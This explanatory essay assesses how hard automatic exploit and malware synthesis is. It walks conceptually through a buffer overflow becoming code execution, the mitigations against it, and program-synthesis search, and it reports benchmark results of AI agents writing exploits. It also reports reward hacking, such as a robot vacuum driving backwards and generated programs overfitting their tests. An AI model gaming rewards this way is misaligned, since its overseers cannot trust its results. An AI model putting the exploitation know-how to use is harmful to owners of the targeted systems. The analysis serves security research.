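# How hard automatic malware and exploit synthesis is, and what program synthesis results show

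## What must a program do to break into a computer and install itself?

Automatic exploit and malware synthesis is the attempt to have a machine write the code that breaks into computers, which skilled people have mostly written by hand. An essay from about 2018 raised the question of whether methods like those that had mastered chess and Go from scratch might soon generate, unaided, code that enters another computer and installs itself there. At the time, such systems could write only tiny programs. Breaking in consists of several quite different jobs, and a system can be good at one and hopeless at the next, so a useful answer has to consider each job separately.

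### Flaws, exploits and malware

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone make the software do something its security rules forbid. CERT/CC, which has long coordinated vulnerability reports, uses a broader definition in *Vulnerability* that includes bad configuration and unexpected interactions between systems. A flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about is a zero-day. Once someone has disclosed or patched it, it becomes an N-day, which attackers can still use as long as people run the old version.

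Most bugs are not vulnerabilities, or nobody knows whether they are. *Automatic Exploit Generation* describes how a team at Carnegie Mellon University used a crude script to feed odd inputs to 1,168 programs from the Debian operating system. After about 13 minutes the team had 756 crashes, which they traced to 52 distinct bugs in 29 programs. An input that triggers a vulnerability is called a proof of concept, and often it only crashes the program. Finding crashes is easy. Working out which of the 52 bugs would let an intruder in is harder, and the answer can depend on details that the source code does not show. For instance, writing 12 bytes into an 11-byte space is an error in C, but probably a harmless one, because most compilers round the space up.

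An exploit is an input or program that uses a vulnerability to cause a forbidden effect, such as running the attacker's code. Malware is software that acts against the owner of the computer it runs on. A worm is malware that copies itself to other machines, and IEEE's *Worm* adds that it needs no host file or help from a user. Installation code places a program on another machine and keeps it running there. An exploit doesn't have to install anything, since it may only read one secret file and leave nothing behind. Malware can also arrive without an exploit, for example as an email attachment that somebody opens.

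For the question at hand, the work divides roughly as follows.

| Stage | The task | How an attacker can tell that it worked |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a flaw | Pick out the few lines of a large program that break a security rule | Often not at all, until something triggers the flaw |
| Triggering it | Build an input that reaches those lines in the right circumstances | The program crashes or misbehaves |
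| Gaining control | Turn the misbehaviour into actions of the attacker's choice | The attacker's code runs |
| Installing | Place a program on the machine and keep it there | The program survives a restart |
| Spreading | Find more machines and get into each of them | A copy runs on a second machine |
| Staying undetected | Look harmless to software and people the attacker cannot see | Nothing happens, which is also what happens when defenders watch quietly |

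Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin drew up a well-known list of this kind in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, a 2011 paper from the defence company Lockheed Martin. The list has seven phases, from reconnaissance to the intruder's final objective, and they called it a kill chain because a failure at any phase stops the whole intrusion. If six stages each succeed 90% of the time, independently, the whole sequence succeeds 53% of the time. If each succeeds half the time, the sequence succeeds less than 2% of the time. Real stages are not independent, and an attacker can often retry, so these numbers are only a reason not to assume that skill at one stage means skill at all of them.

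However, an attacker does not have to write every part from scratch. Installation code resembles ordinary software, and much of it works regardless of which flaw let the attacker in. Hutchins and colleagues noted that intruders typically used an automated tool to combine a ready-made remote-control program with an exploit. The exploit is the part that someone has to fit to a particular flaw in a particular program.

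### From a crash to control

Many of the most serious flaws are errors in how a program handles memory. *CHERI under Fault Injection* (Schreyer, 2026) cites a Google estimate that such errors make up about 75% of the vulnerabilities that attackers exploit as zero-days.

A hotel's booking server might be written in C, a language in which the programmer must check that data fits the space reserved for it. In this example, the server reserves room for a 64-character name, then copies in the name it receives without checking its length. Next to the name, it stores the memory address of the guest's notes. A little further along is the return address, where the processor resumes when the current routine finishes.

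Someone now sends a name a thousand letters long. The extra letters overwrite both addresses, so the processor resumes at a place where there is no code, and the server crashes. At this point the input is a proof of concept that can only crash the server.

The attacker next works out which letters landed on which value, and sends a name that replaces only the address of the notes. When the attacker asks for the notes, the server displays whatever is stored at the substituted address. Being able to read memory that should be out of reach is an example of a primitive, a reusable ability gained partway through an exploit. If guests can also edit their notes, the attacker can use the same method to write to memory. With both abilities, the attacker can change the return address so that the processor resumes at instructions the attacker has chosen. Once the attacker can run any instructions at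 all, they have achieved arbitrary code execution.

*Automatic Exploit Generation* explains that the trick works because memory holds return addresses alongside ordinary data, and nothing stops a careless update of the data from overwriting the addresses. In *How to Secure Existing C and C++ Software without Memory Safety*, Erlingsson (2025) calls the result a "weird machine", a corrupted program that can execute in a vast number of ways its programmer never wrote. An exploit is in effect a program for that machine, and the attacker first has to discover the machine's instructions. This is almost literally true on modern systems, which do not execute memory that holds data, so attackers instead string together fragments of code already in the server. With enough fragments, they can express any computation, according to Portland State University's *Memory Corruption and Exploit Mitigations*.

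Blocking the execution of data is a mitigation, a defence that makes vulnerabilities harder to exploit without removing them. Three other mitigations come up often.

A stack canary is a secret value stored before the return address. The server checks the canary before using the return address, and stops if the canary has changed. The thousand-letter name overwrites the canary on its way to the return address, so the server stops before using the overwritten address. The canary doesn't protect the address of the notes, which comes earlier in memory, and an attacker who can read the canary can write the correct value back.

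With address randomisation, the system loads code and data at different places each time the program starts, so an attacker who can write anywhere in memory no longer knows where to write. *SoK*, a survey of memory defences by Jacobs, Ammar and Volckaert, distinguishes four things an attacker may need to know: the location of code, the content of code, the location of data and the meaning of data. One step may need several of these at once. For example, to overwrite a return address usefully, an attacker may need to know both where it is stored and where the desired code is. The ability to read memory is therefore very valuable, because randomisation usually moves whole blocks, and one leaked address reveals the locations of its neighbours in the same block.

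A sandbox confines a program so that an attacker who fully controls the program still has little control of the computer. If the hotel's server runs in a sandbox that lets it access only its own bookings, an attacker with arbitrary code execution inside it has nowhere to install anything and needs a second flaw to get out. Some sandboxes work inside a single program. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) describes the one in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser, which replaces raw memory addresses with entries in a table so that corrupting an object no longer gives an attacker direct access to arbitrary memory.

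As a rough rule, one good defence that blocks any stage of the kill chain stops the attack. Within the single stage of gaining control, though, one defence may not be enough. Jacobs and colleagues model exploitation as a graph whose points are capabilities and whose lines are actions that lead from one capability to another. A defence removes some of the lines, and it stops the attack only if no other route remains. In the hotel's server, the canary blocks the direct route to the return address, but the route through the guest's notes stays open.

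### Writing programs by search

Program synthesis is the automatic construction of a program that meets a stated specification. *Program Synthesis* (Gulwani, Polozov and Singh, 2017) describes any such system by the kind of specification it accepts, the space of candidate programs it considers, and how it searches that space.

A specification by example for reversing a list might require that 1, 2, 3 become 3, 2, 1. Sorting from high to low also meets this specification, as does swapping the first and last entries or printing 3, 2, 1 regardless of the input. A second example, in which 5, 1, 8, 2 becomes 2, 8, 1, 5, rules out all three alternatives. Practical tools face the same problem. Gulwani and colleagues report that millions of programs may fit a single example in FlashFill, the Excel feature that learns text edits from examples.

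Another difficulty is that the number of possible programs grows exponentially with their length. Suppose that a language has ten basic operations and that a program is a string of them. At a million tests a second, a computer could test all 100,000 programs of five operations in a tenth of a second, but it would need about three million years to test the 10²⁰ programs of twenty operations. Gulwani and colleagues reported in 2017 that a leading system for finding shorter versions of existing code could explore a space of 10⁷⁹ programs, whereas finding an expert's version of MD5, a standard routine for computing a file's fingerprint, meant exploring a space of 10⁵⁹⁴³.

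The simplest search method tries every program, shortest first. Others reason backwards from the desired output, hand the problem to a logic solver, or make random changes to a candidate and keep the ones that help. All of them need some guidance towards the right program to avoid the numbers above. This guidance can be knowledge supplied at the start. If the programmer provides the outline "go through the list and do something with each entry", the search only has to find the "something", which cuts the time from three million years to almost nothing.

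It can also be feedback along the way. An all-or-nothing reward gives a score only for complete success, so every program that fails to reverse a list gets the same score. A graded reward also rises with partial success, for example with the number of entries in the right place. But graded rewards are easy to get wrong. By that measure, a program that returns 1, 2, 3 unchanged scores one third, because the 2 is already in the right place, while a program that outputs 0, 3, 2, 1 scores nothing, even though it only needs to drop the 0. Gulwani and colleagues mention a system called STOKE that addresses this problem by giving credit for nearly correct values in the wrong location.

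Writing an exploit can also be treated as program synthesis, where the candidates are inputs to the flawed program and the specification is that some forbidden effect must occur. This specification is unusually convenient because it is short and a machine can check it. "Read this file, which you have no permission to read" fits on one line. For much ordinary software, a complete description of what users want would be about as long as the program itself, and users often do not know what they want until they see a version of it. An automatic check that the specification has been met is called an oracle. In *ExploitGym*, a test of AI agents (language models that work in a loop, using tools and reacting to the results), the oracle is a freshly generated secret that an agent can reach only by running code it should not be able to run. Obtaining the secret proves a break-in but not that the agent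 used the intended flaw, so Wang and colleagues also have another AI agent review the attempt.

The hotel server crashes whether a name misses the return address by one character or by five hundred, so a crash doesn't show how close the attempt came. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026), another test of AI agents, therefore scores sixteen steps of an exploit separately.

### What "hard" can mean

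Wang and colleagues gave AI agents two hours to exploit each of 898 real vulnerabilities, with the standard defences switched off. The best performer in their May 2026 results, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, exploited 157, or about 17%.

Ranking models by cost per working exploit can give a different order than ranking them by success rate. In the same results, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 15 times and the newer Opus 4.7 only 7 times, but Opus 4.6 cost an average of $21.76 per task and Opus 4.7 cost $3.40. Dividing each model's total cost by its successes gives roughly $1,300 per working exploit for Opus 4.6 and $440 for Opus 4.7. Their successful runs cost nearly the same, at $8.08 and $8.64, so almost all of the difference comes from spending on failed runs, which a success rate leaves out.

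A time limit is awkward too, since an agent may be slow only because its provider's servers are busy. Lee and Brumley instead allow 300 turns per attempt, where a turn is one round of thinking plus one use of a tool. They also reject a spending limit, because it would penalise models whose providers charge more per word.

Laboratory tests mostly leave out the consequences of repeated attempts. An agent in *ExploitGym* can reset its target to a clean state and try again. A real hotel would presumably investigate if its booking server kept crashing.

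The amount of human help bears most directly on whether an agent worked "unaided". Wang and colleagues give the agent a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, but by default not the patch that fixes it. Lee and Brumley supply the patch but no triggering input, and in some runs they also coach the agent midway. Neither team asks the agent to find the flaw, install anything lasting or spread to a second machine.

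## Does writing an exploit resemble learning chess or Go?

The essay *Neural program synthesis is a dangerous technology* describes a harder task than either of those tests. Its writer, who posted it to the forum LessWrong on 12 January 2018 under the name syllogism, imagined a learning system that generates a program able to install itself on another computer on the network, without anyone first pointing it to a flaw.

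Neural networks were already generating small programs by reinforcement learning (trial and error with a score for the result). The writer's examples were dividing two numbers and reversing a string of letters. The writer accepted that there might be another large gap in difficulty between these programs and more interesting ones, but asked what would happen if there wasn't. If writing a virus were much easier than mastering chess, every newly infected computer could help improve and spread the malware. The improvements would apply to the process that generates malware, so new attacks might arrive faster than anyone could patch the flaws. The writer expected the first big AI safety crisis to be "robot flu, not robot uprising", because none of this would need general intelligence.

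The writer's claim that the viruses of the day couldn't mutate is wrong as stated. Since about 1990, some viruses have scrambled their own code with each copy to hide from antivirus software. But these changes don't alter what the virus does, and the essay is about malware that gets better at breaking in.

A comment below the essay raised a more serious problem. Writing a program to a simple specification is a big jump away from finding the newest processor bug without help, realising that an attacker could use it, and then building the attack. (The bug was probably Meltdown or Spectre, two processor flaws disclosed that month.) The conclusion in the discussion was that the jump was "just a big one" and not "AI-complete", meaning as hard as building a generally intelligent machine. Another reader asked whether the essay assumed that all computers are equally vulnerable. The writer said it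 did not, since a Windows 95 machine obviously has more exploits than a carefully firewalled Linux server.

The jump is big because an exploit's short specification doesn't show how to meet it. Someone could have written "run my code on that machine" long before anyone knew about Meltdown, but it wouldn't have pointed them to the processor. Whether a system can find the way by itself depends on what it learns from its failed attempts.

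### How much feedback a blind search needs

The essay mainly argues that a program generator needs some way to tell which partial programs are promising. A combination lock with four ten-digit dials shows why. It has 10,000 combinations, and a thief who can only pull the handle may have to try them all. If each dial clicks at its correct digit, the thief needs at most ten tries per dial, or 40 in total.

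The writer applied this idea to someone who knows only that the desired program is a sequence of characters. With feedback on each character, that person soon finds the program by trial and error. With feedback on each pair of characters, the search is harder but still succeeds. With feedback only after each complete line, it probably wouldn't finish in a human lifetime.

The essay gives no numbers, but they are easy to work out. Suppose that there are A possible characters, that the program is L characters long, and that feedback arrives after every k characters. A block of k characters has Aᵏ possible contents, and the program has L/k blocks, so a blind search needs at most

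(L/k) × Aᵏ

trials. The table below uses 96 characters (those on an English keyboard plus the line break), a program of 1,000 characters, and a computer that tests a million candidates a second.

| Feedback after every | Trials, at most | Time, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 character | 96,000 | a tenth of a second |
| 2 characters | 4.6 million | 5 seconds |
| 4 characters | 21 billion | 6 hours |
| 5 characters | 1.6 trillion | 19 days |
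| 8 characters | 9 × 10¹⁷ | 29,000 years |
| 40 characters (one line) | 5 × 10⁸⁰ | about 10⁶⁷ years |
| 1,000 characters (the whole program) | 10¹⁹⁸² | about 10¹⁹⁶⁹ years |

At this speed, six characters take about 4 years to search and seven take about 340, which is longer than a human lifetime. So the essay's remark about whole lines is a considerable understatement. The speed is also optimistic. If each trial takes a second, because a program has to start up and contact another machine, the search could take up to 53 days even with feedback on every pair of characters.

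Many different texts can do the same job, but the formula assumes that only one is correct. Exploits also often contain a lot of filler. In the hotel's booking server, most of the thousand letters in the overlong name can be anything, and only the few that land on an important address matter. If just eight of the 1,000 characters matter, a random text works about once in 7 × 10¹⁵ attempts, which takes some 230 years at a million attempts a second. That is far less than 10¹⁹⁶⁹ years, but a person could still write the exploit sooner.

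The formula also assumes that the searcher can judge each block as soon as it is in place, which is rarely possible with programs. A program that reverses a list might begin by counting the entries or by creating an empty list, and whether either is right depends on what follows. The steps of an exploit can be even harder to judge, because an early step that rearranges the target's memory may have no visible effect until the last step uses it.

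The writer warned that there might be plenty of obvious rewards for partial success, which would make malware very easy to generate, and suggested three signs of progress: the program exits without an error, connects to the target's network address, and has a long and varied exchange with the target. However, an empty program exits without an error, and an ordinary web browser does all three without breaking into anything. A system trained on these rewards would most likely learn to exchange ordinary traffic with the target. The rewards could even steer it away from exploits, because the first sign of a useful memory flaw is often a server crash, which ends the exchange.

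Mistakes of this kind are common in reinforcement learning. The security technologist Bruce Schneier collected several in the Belfer Center's *The Coming AI Hackers* (2021). In one, a programmer tried to stop a robot vacuum cleaner from bumping into furniture by rewarding it for not hitting its bumper sensors. The robot learned to drive backwards, because it had no sensors on the back.

Finally, the formula assumes no prior knowledge, and this assumption matters most. A system that has seen a great deal of code can guess each character from the ones before it, even with no feedback on the program it is writing. If each guess is right 90% of the time, the chance of getting all 1,000 characters right is about one in 6 × 10⁴⁵. At 99% it is one in 23,000, and at 99.9% it is better than one in three. Prior knowledge can therefore replace feedback, but only if it makes the guesses very accurate.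 The systems that the essay discussed in early 2018 had almost no prior knowledge.

### How AlphaGo Zero learned Go

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid, and the one who controls more of the board at the end wins. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes how AlphaGo Zero, a system from the AI company DeepMind, started from random play and learned without any human games.

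AlphaGo Zero's neural network takes in the current position and a few earlier ones, and produces two outputs. The policy is a list of probabilities, one for each of the 361 points on the board and one for passing. The value is a number estimating how likely the current player is to win, where +1 is a certain win and −1 a certain loss. Before training, the network's settings are random, so both outputs are useless.

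Before each move, the system runs a tree search of possible continuations, making 1,600 simulations in about 0.4 seconds. Each simulation follows one line of play from the current position until it reaches a position the search hasn't examined yet. The network estimates the value of that position, and the search uses the estimate to update the average value of every move that led there.

At each step of a simulation, the search picks the move with the highest total of Q and U. Q is the average value found so far for that move. U is a bonus for moves that the policy favours but the search has rarely tried:

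U = c × P × √(total visits) / (1 + N)

Here P is the probability that the policy assigns to the move, N is the number of times the search has tried it, and c sets how much the search explores. Suppose c is 1 and the search has made 100 visits from some position. A likely move with P = 0.5, N = 80 and Q = 0.10 gets a bonus of about 0.06, for a total of 0.16. An unlikely move with P = 0.1, N = 4 and Q = 0.05 gets a bonus of 0.2, for a total of 0.25, so the next simulation tries the unlikely move. If that simulation goes badly, the move's Q falls and the search returns to the likely move.

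After the simulations, the moves the search tried most often are usually much better than the ones the policy would have picked alone. The system plays one of them, then does the same for the other side, and keeps alternating until the game ends. This is self-play, in which a system improves by playing against copies of itself.

For every position in the game, the system stores the position, the search's preferences among the moves (π) and the eventual winner (z, which is +1 or −1 from the point of view of the player to move). Training then adjusts the network to reduce

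(z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is the error in the value v, so the network learns to predict who will win. The second is smallest when the policy p agrees with the search, so the network learns to guess at once what the search took 1,600 simulations to work out. The third keeps the network's settings θ small, so that it doesn't simply memorise old games. (This c is a different constant from the one in the search.)

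A better network improves the next search, which produces better games for training. To avoid training on games from a weaker network, DeepMind tested each new version in 400 games against the best one so far, and used it to generate training games only if it won more than 55% of them.

AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in three days. After three hours of training, it focused on capturing stones, like a human beginner. After 36 hours it was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. After 72 hours it beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to 0, running on 4 of Google's specialised AI chips while AlphaGo Lee used 48. A larger network, which trained for 40 days and 29 million games, won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, an intermediate version that had beaten top professionals 60–0 online.

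Much of this strength came from the search. On the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning about three games in four, the larger AlphaGo Zero had a rating of 5,185. Without search, its network played the move it gave the highest probability and had a rating of 3,055, slightly below the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the European champion in 2015.

Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to imitate strong human players. It predicted professionals' moves better than the self-taught player did, but the self-taught player was winning more within 24 hours. In Go, at least, human examples were unnecessary and may not even have helped in the long run.

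### The same method in chess and shogi

Two months later, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaZero, which applied nearly the same method to chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. The team trained a separate network for each game. Because chess and shogi can end in draws, the network predicted the expected result, with a draw worth 0, instead of the chance of winning. The team also dropped the 55% test and a trick that depends on the symmetry of the Go board.

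AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a champion chess program, after 4 hours of training. After 9 hours and 44 million training games, it played Stockfish 100 times at one minute a move, winning 28 games and drawing 72. AlphaZero examined 80,000 positions a second and Stockfish 70 million, so AlphaZero's network was evidently good at choosing which to examine. In shogi, it won 90 games against the champion program Elmo, drew 2 and lost 8.

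Training took only hours because DeepMind used 5,000 chips to generate the games. The 9 hours of chess training would have taken a single chip about five years.

According to *Learning to Play* (2026), chess has about 10⁴⁷ possible positions and shogi about 10⁷¹. Yet AlphaZero passed the shogi program Elmo in less than 2 hours, half the time it needed to pass the chess program Stockfish. Elmo may have been easier to beat, but the number of possible positions is clearly a poor guide to how hard a game is to learn. *Learning to Play* also credits AlphaZero as the first program to show that a general method can also be strong.

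### Why a reward at the end was enough

Neither system got credit for partial success. A player who captured forty stones and lost scored the same as one who played at random and lost. By the essay's reasoning, this all-or-nothing reward should have made Go very hard. A game with about 250 possible moves per turn and 150 turns can go in roughly 10³⁶⁰ ways, far too many to search blindly.

But a Go player only has to beat the opponent, not find one correct sequence of moves, and in self-play the opponent is equally good. Two random players will each win about half of their games, so even the first games include both wins and losses to compare. Moves that help even slightly appear more often in the wins. The opponent improves along with the player, so the win rate stays near half throughout training. Chess is a little less convenient because most games between random players are drawn, but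 some end in checkmate.

Information theory can measure the difference. A result with a 50% chance carries one bit of information, the most a yes-or-no result can carry. An attempt that succeeds once in a million carries about 0.00002 bits on average, so it takes about 47,000 such attempts to learn as much as from one game with even odds. A random 1,000-character text has a one in 10¹⁹⁸² chance of matching a single correct answer, so a failed attempt carries almost no information.

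A game's final result is still a crude training signal, because it gives the same label to every move the winner made, including the blunders. Averaging over millions of games corrects most of this. The tree search also helps, because it supplies a preferred move in every position without waiting for the result. During the three-day run, the network trained on about 1.4 billion positions (with some repeats), each with a preferred move from the search.

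The essay's argument leaves out the effect of the value output. Once the network can predict the winner from the middle of a game, each move that raises the prediction counts as progress, so the system has in effect built a graded reward from all-or-nothing results. This works only if the results vary. A network trained only on failed exploits would learn to predict failure everywhere, and its search would have no basis for preferring one attempt to another.

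Random inputs crash programs often enough for blind trial and error to be useful in triggering flaws. The crude script in *Automatic Exploit Generation* caused hundreds of crashes within minutes. Trial and error gives much less feedback on the next step, because random inputs almost never take control of a program. Priority queue training, a method for tiny programs that trains repeatedly on the best candidates so far, doesn't solve this if every candidate scores zero.

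### Hacking as a game

Schneier thought in 2021 that finding vulnerabilities was a natural job for machine learning. His reasons, given in the Belfer Center's *Exploring a World of AI Hackers*, were the huge amount of input data, the pattern matching involved, and "goals that permit reinforcement". His evidence was modest, since the system that won a 2016 contest for automatic hackers came last against human teams at the same conference. Still, he guessed that machines would routinely beat the human teams within a decade.

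Schneier's reasons don't all apply to the same task. Data and pattern matching help find flaws, where a system reads code line by line looking for something that resembles a known mistake, though he added that someone must be able to teach it what a vulnerability looks like. Turning the flaw into an exploit depends much more on reinforcement.

He also explained that a system needs formal rules, a goal, and feedback on its performance before it can start. Unlike most human institutions, Go has all three, and nothing outside the game affects play. Schneier doubted that an AI could have invented the curved hockey stick, because it would have to understand the players' bodies and the aerodynamics of the puck as well as the rulebook. He therefore regarded ambiguity as a defence, at least for a while. Software gets little protection from ambiguity because a computer runs its instructions exactly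 as written, so by this measure breaking into a program is closer to Go than to ice hockey.

Some people in computer security have proposed turning hacking into a game for an AI to learn. The proposal starts with reverse engineering, the slow work of figuring out what a compiled program does without its source code. A person doing this needs meaningful names for the program's variables and functions, but a machine might not. It could guess which variables and functions matter for a goal such as extracting a secret key, test the guesses by changing values while the program runs, and drop the unlikely ones. At the end, a simple test shows whether the attack worked.

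The proposal is plausible up to a point. DeepMind later turned one kind of programming into a game with AlphaDev, a relative of AlphaZero that writes short sorting routines. But the proposal is weak at the step where the machine learns which guesses are unlikely. A clear way to win isn't enough for that step, because the machine needs results that differ from one guess to the next, and treating the task as a game doesn't provide them.

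### Where the comparison breaks down

Silver and colleagues wrote that their approach to Go applied most directly to "zero-sum games of perfect information", in which one side's gain is the other's loss and nothing is hidden. Writing an exploit fits some parts of that description better than others.

| | Chess and Go | Writing an exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | Complete and short | Exact, but spread over a large program and the machine it runs on |
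| Possible moves | 362 in Go, 4,672 in AlphaZero's encoding of chess | Any input that the program accepts |
| Simulator | Perfect and fast | A local copy of the target, if the attacker can get one |
| Hidden information | None | Memory addresses, versions, settings and defenders |
| Opponent | A copy of the player | A program that stays the same until someone changes it |
| Test of success | Win, draw or loss | A short check for control, but none for staying unnoticed |

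Both systems learned "from scratch" in that they used no human games, but they had perfect knowledge of the rules. They used the rules to list the legal moves, work out the position after each move, recognise the end of the game and score it. The network's input also had the same grid shape as the board.

An attacker can have the rules of a program in the same sense, because the code and the processor together determine what every input does. But those rules don't include a list of sensible moves. An input of 1,000 bytes can take about 10²⁴⁰⁸ forms, and nearly all of them do nothing interesting. The useful moves are primitives, such as the ability to read forbidden memory, and the attacker has to discover them before using them, whereas a chess player knows from the start how each piece moves.

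The lack of a simulator matters less for widely used software, because attackers can practise on their own copies. Anyone can install a popular browser or operating system, attack it as often as they like without alerting anybody, and reset it after every crash. They can also pause it and look at its memory, which they could not do on the real target. If the hotel had its booking server specially written, an outsider may have no copy to practise on.

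Testing an exploit is slower than simulating a move in a board game. AlphaGo Zero ran about 4,000 simulations a second, each adding a single position to its search, whereas one attempt at a browser exploit may require starting the browser. The local copy used for practice can also differ from the target in its version or settings, in which case an attack that depends on those details will fail on the target even though it worked on the copy.

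Hidden information causes a more specific problem. Because of address randomisation, memorising the addresses on a local copy doesn't reveal the target's addresses. A system can still practise discovering them, as long as the addresses change at every training attempt. Self-play can also work with hidden information. Silver and colleagues mention earlier programs that used it to reach a high level at Scrabble and poker, where players hide their tiles or cards.

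The greatest difference is that a good Go player adapts to an opponent, while a program under attack mostly stays the same. An exploit that works today will therefore probably work tomorrow. But it also means that nobody adjusts the difficulty for a system that is still learning. A beginner that attacks a modern browser with all its defences switched on will fail every time, however often it tries.

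A trainer could set the difficulty by hand, starting the system on small programs with planted flaws and no mitigations and moving to harder ones whenever it succeeds about half the time. Each attempt would then provide as much information as an even game of Go. Two systems could also train against each other, with one writing or patching programs and the other attacking them. However, they might become expert in flaws that only they would produce. This hardly matters in Go, where self-play follows the same rules as any other game, but a system that has mastered artificial flaws still has to break into software that people wrote.

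Another option is to keep the difficult target and reward each step of an exploit, as *ExploitBench* does with sixteen steps. The learner then earns credit well before it gains control, but someone has to know what the steps are, and a beginner still has to be able to complete the first one.

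## What did program synthesis achieve on small tasks?

By 2018, computers could write programs from scratch as long as the programs were very short. The main results date from about 2011 to 2023. They are a poor guide to what AI can do in 2026, because language models trained on code now do most of this work. But they are still good evidence of what a search can achieve with little or no knowledge of programming, which is the scenario in the essay.

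### Learning from the ten best programs

In *Neural Program Synthesis with Priority Queue Training* (2018), Abolafia, Norouzi and colleagues at Google Brain came close to testing that situation. They gave a neural network no sample programs to imitate, only a score for each program it wrote.

The programs were in BF, a language with only eight symbols. A BF program works on a row of memory cells, with a pointer at one of them. Two symbols move the pointer right or left, two add 1 to the current cell or subtract 1 from it, one reads the next input value into the cell, and one prints the cell. The last two are brackets around a loop, which repeats until the current cell is zero. In principle, this is enough to write any program. The only possible syntax error is an unmatched bracket, and the team set the system to ignore those. Any string of BF symbols therefore runs, whereas a random string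 of characters is almost never a valid C program.

The network was tiny, with two layers of 35 units. It wrote programs one symbol at a time, each choice depending on the symbols before it. Training repeated four steps:

1. The network writes a batch of programs, picking each symbol at random according to its current probabilities.
2. The computer runs each program on some tests and scores the output.
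3. A list called the priority queue keeps the ten best programs so far, without duplicates.
4. Training adjusts the network to make those ten programs more likely.

In the last step, the network's settings change so as to increase

(1/10) × Σ log p(program)

where the sum runs over the ten programs and p is the probability that the network would write each one. An extra term rewards variety, so that the network doesn't end up writing the same program over and over. The team settled on ten because the network could easily memorise a much shorter list, and a much longer one would contain too many bad programs.

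In the main experiment every program had 100 symbols, which allows 8¹⁰⁰ or about 10⁹⁰ candidates. Each run could test at most 20 million of them, and the team made 25 runs for each of 26 tasks. A run succeeded if it found a program that passed all the training tests, usually 16 of them. The team then checked that program on tests the search had not used, bringing the total to 1,000 per task.

On average, 13.0 of the 25 runs passed the training tests, but only 5.7 also passed the held-out ones. The results varied widely between tasks.

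| Task | Runs that passed the training tests (of 25) | Runs that passed the held-out tests too |
|---|---|---|
| Add two numbers | 25 | 25 |
| Reverse a list | 20 | 20 |
| Count the entries in a list | 25 | 12 |
| Remove the last entry | 25 | 9 |
| Move the first entry to the end | 25 | 0 |
| Remove every 1 from a list | 18 | 0 |
| Print a list twice | 3 | 1 |
| Print a list three times | 0 | 0 |
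| Extract part of a list (substring) | 0 | 0 |
| Halve a number (divide-2) | 0 | 0 |
| Remove repeated neighbours (dedup) | 0 | 0 |

Abolafia and colleagues also tried ordinary reinforcement learning, which adjusts the network towards each program in proportion to its score and then discards the program. It averaged 3.3 successful runs on the training tests, barely more than the 2.5 for random search. They guessed that the queue does better because it saves progress while the network explores. A genetic algorithm, which splices together pieces of good programs and makes random changes, averaged 8.6. On the held-out tests it averaged 4.3, not far behind the new method's 5.7, and it was the only method in the main experiment that produced a program to count the 1s in a list.

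Random search even reversed lists in 2 of its 25 runs, with about 480 million attempts in total and 10⁹⁰ candidates. It could succeed because a working program can be short. The one that the team later published for this task has only 11 symbols, and there are 8.6 billion BF texts of that length. The other 89 symbols can be filler, such as a step right followed by a step left. As with the overlong name sent to the hotel's server, the difficulty depends on how many symbols have to be right.

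### A score for being nearly right

Abolafia and colleagues rejected an all-or-nothing reward because the programs most similar to a correct one may all score zero. They wrote that, in practice, learning needs a somewhat graded reward.

Their score for an output Q, when the correct output is Q*, is

S = d(nothing, Q*) − d(Q, Q*)

The distance d counts how many steps of +1 or −1 separate each number from the correct one. It also adds a fixed penalty for every missing or extra number, which is 27 when the numbers stand for letters. Suppose that the task is to reverse CAT, with A as 1, B as 2 and so on. Leaving aside the marker for the end of the text, the scores are:

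| Output | Score |
|---|---|
| nothing | 0 |
| T | 27 |
| CAT | 47 |
| TA | 54 |
| TAB | 80 |
| TAC | 81 |

A program that prints the word unchanged already gets more than half marks, and each further letter in the right place raises the score. Partial progress therefore shows in the score, much like the combination lock whose dials click. But the score measures distance from the correct answer, so somebody has to know that answer.

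Even with this score, success depended heavily on the choice of tests. For list reversal, the search found no solutions when the team tested programs on random lists of random lengths. It succeeded only with five fixed lists, of lengths one to five. Changing the tests probably made the scores too noisy, because a bad program could outscore a better one if it got easier lists. But fixed tests also make it easier for a program to pass without solving the task.

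### One program that works and two that don't

In a separate experiment, the team added a bonus for short programs, combined the queue with ordinary reinforcement learning, and allowed 500 million attempts per task. This is the program it found for reversing a list:

`,[>,]+[,<.]`

When the input is CAT, the first comma reads C into the first cell. The loop `[>,]` then repeatedly moves right and reads the next letter. After the T there is no more input, so the program reads a zero and leaves the loop. Memory now holds C, A, T and 0, with the pointer at the 0. The plus sign changes this 0 to a 1 so that the program enters the next loop.

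The second loop, `[,<.]`, starts with a read, but no input is left, so it puts a zero in the current cell. It then moves left and prints the T. On the next two rounds it erases the T and prints the A, then erases the A and prints the C. On the last round it erases the C but can't move left, because it is already at the edge. It prints the zero there, which marks the end of the text, and stops. If the program didn't erase the letters, it would get stuck at the left edge printing C forever.

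Many of the generated programs erase memory by reading past the end of the input, a trick nobody had taught the network.

The program for removing every 1 from a list looks equally neat:

`,-[+.,-]+[,.]`

The program copies the list up to the first 1, skips it, and then copies everything else, including any later 1s. Passing a set of tests without learning the general rule is called overfitting.

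Another task was to print the first entry of a list once, the second twice, the third three times, and so on. The published program has separate code for each of the first five entries, with the number of repetitions written out. For the sixth, it prints the entry once and then jumps back to the code that prints five copies. It does the same for a seventh entry, so it prints six copies instead of seven. The program still got full marks because the training lists had at most six entries.

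Rewarding short programs may help a little, because a list of special cases makes a program longer. The short program for moving the first entry to the end works on lists of any length if no entry is zero, while none of the 25 programs from the main experiment passed the held-out tests for that task. But the two faulty programs also came from the experiment that rewarded short programs.

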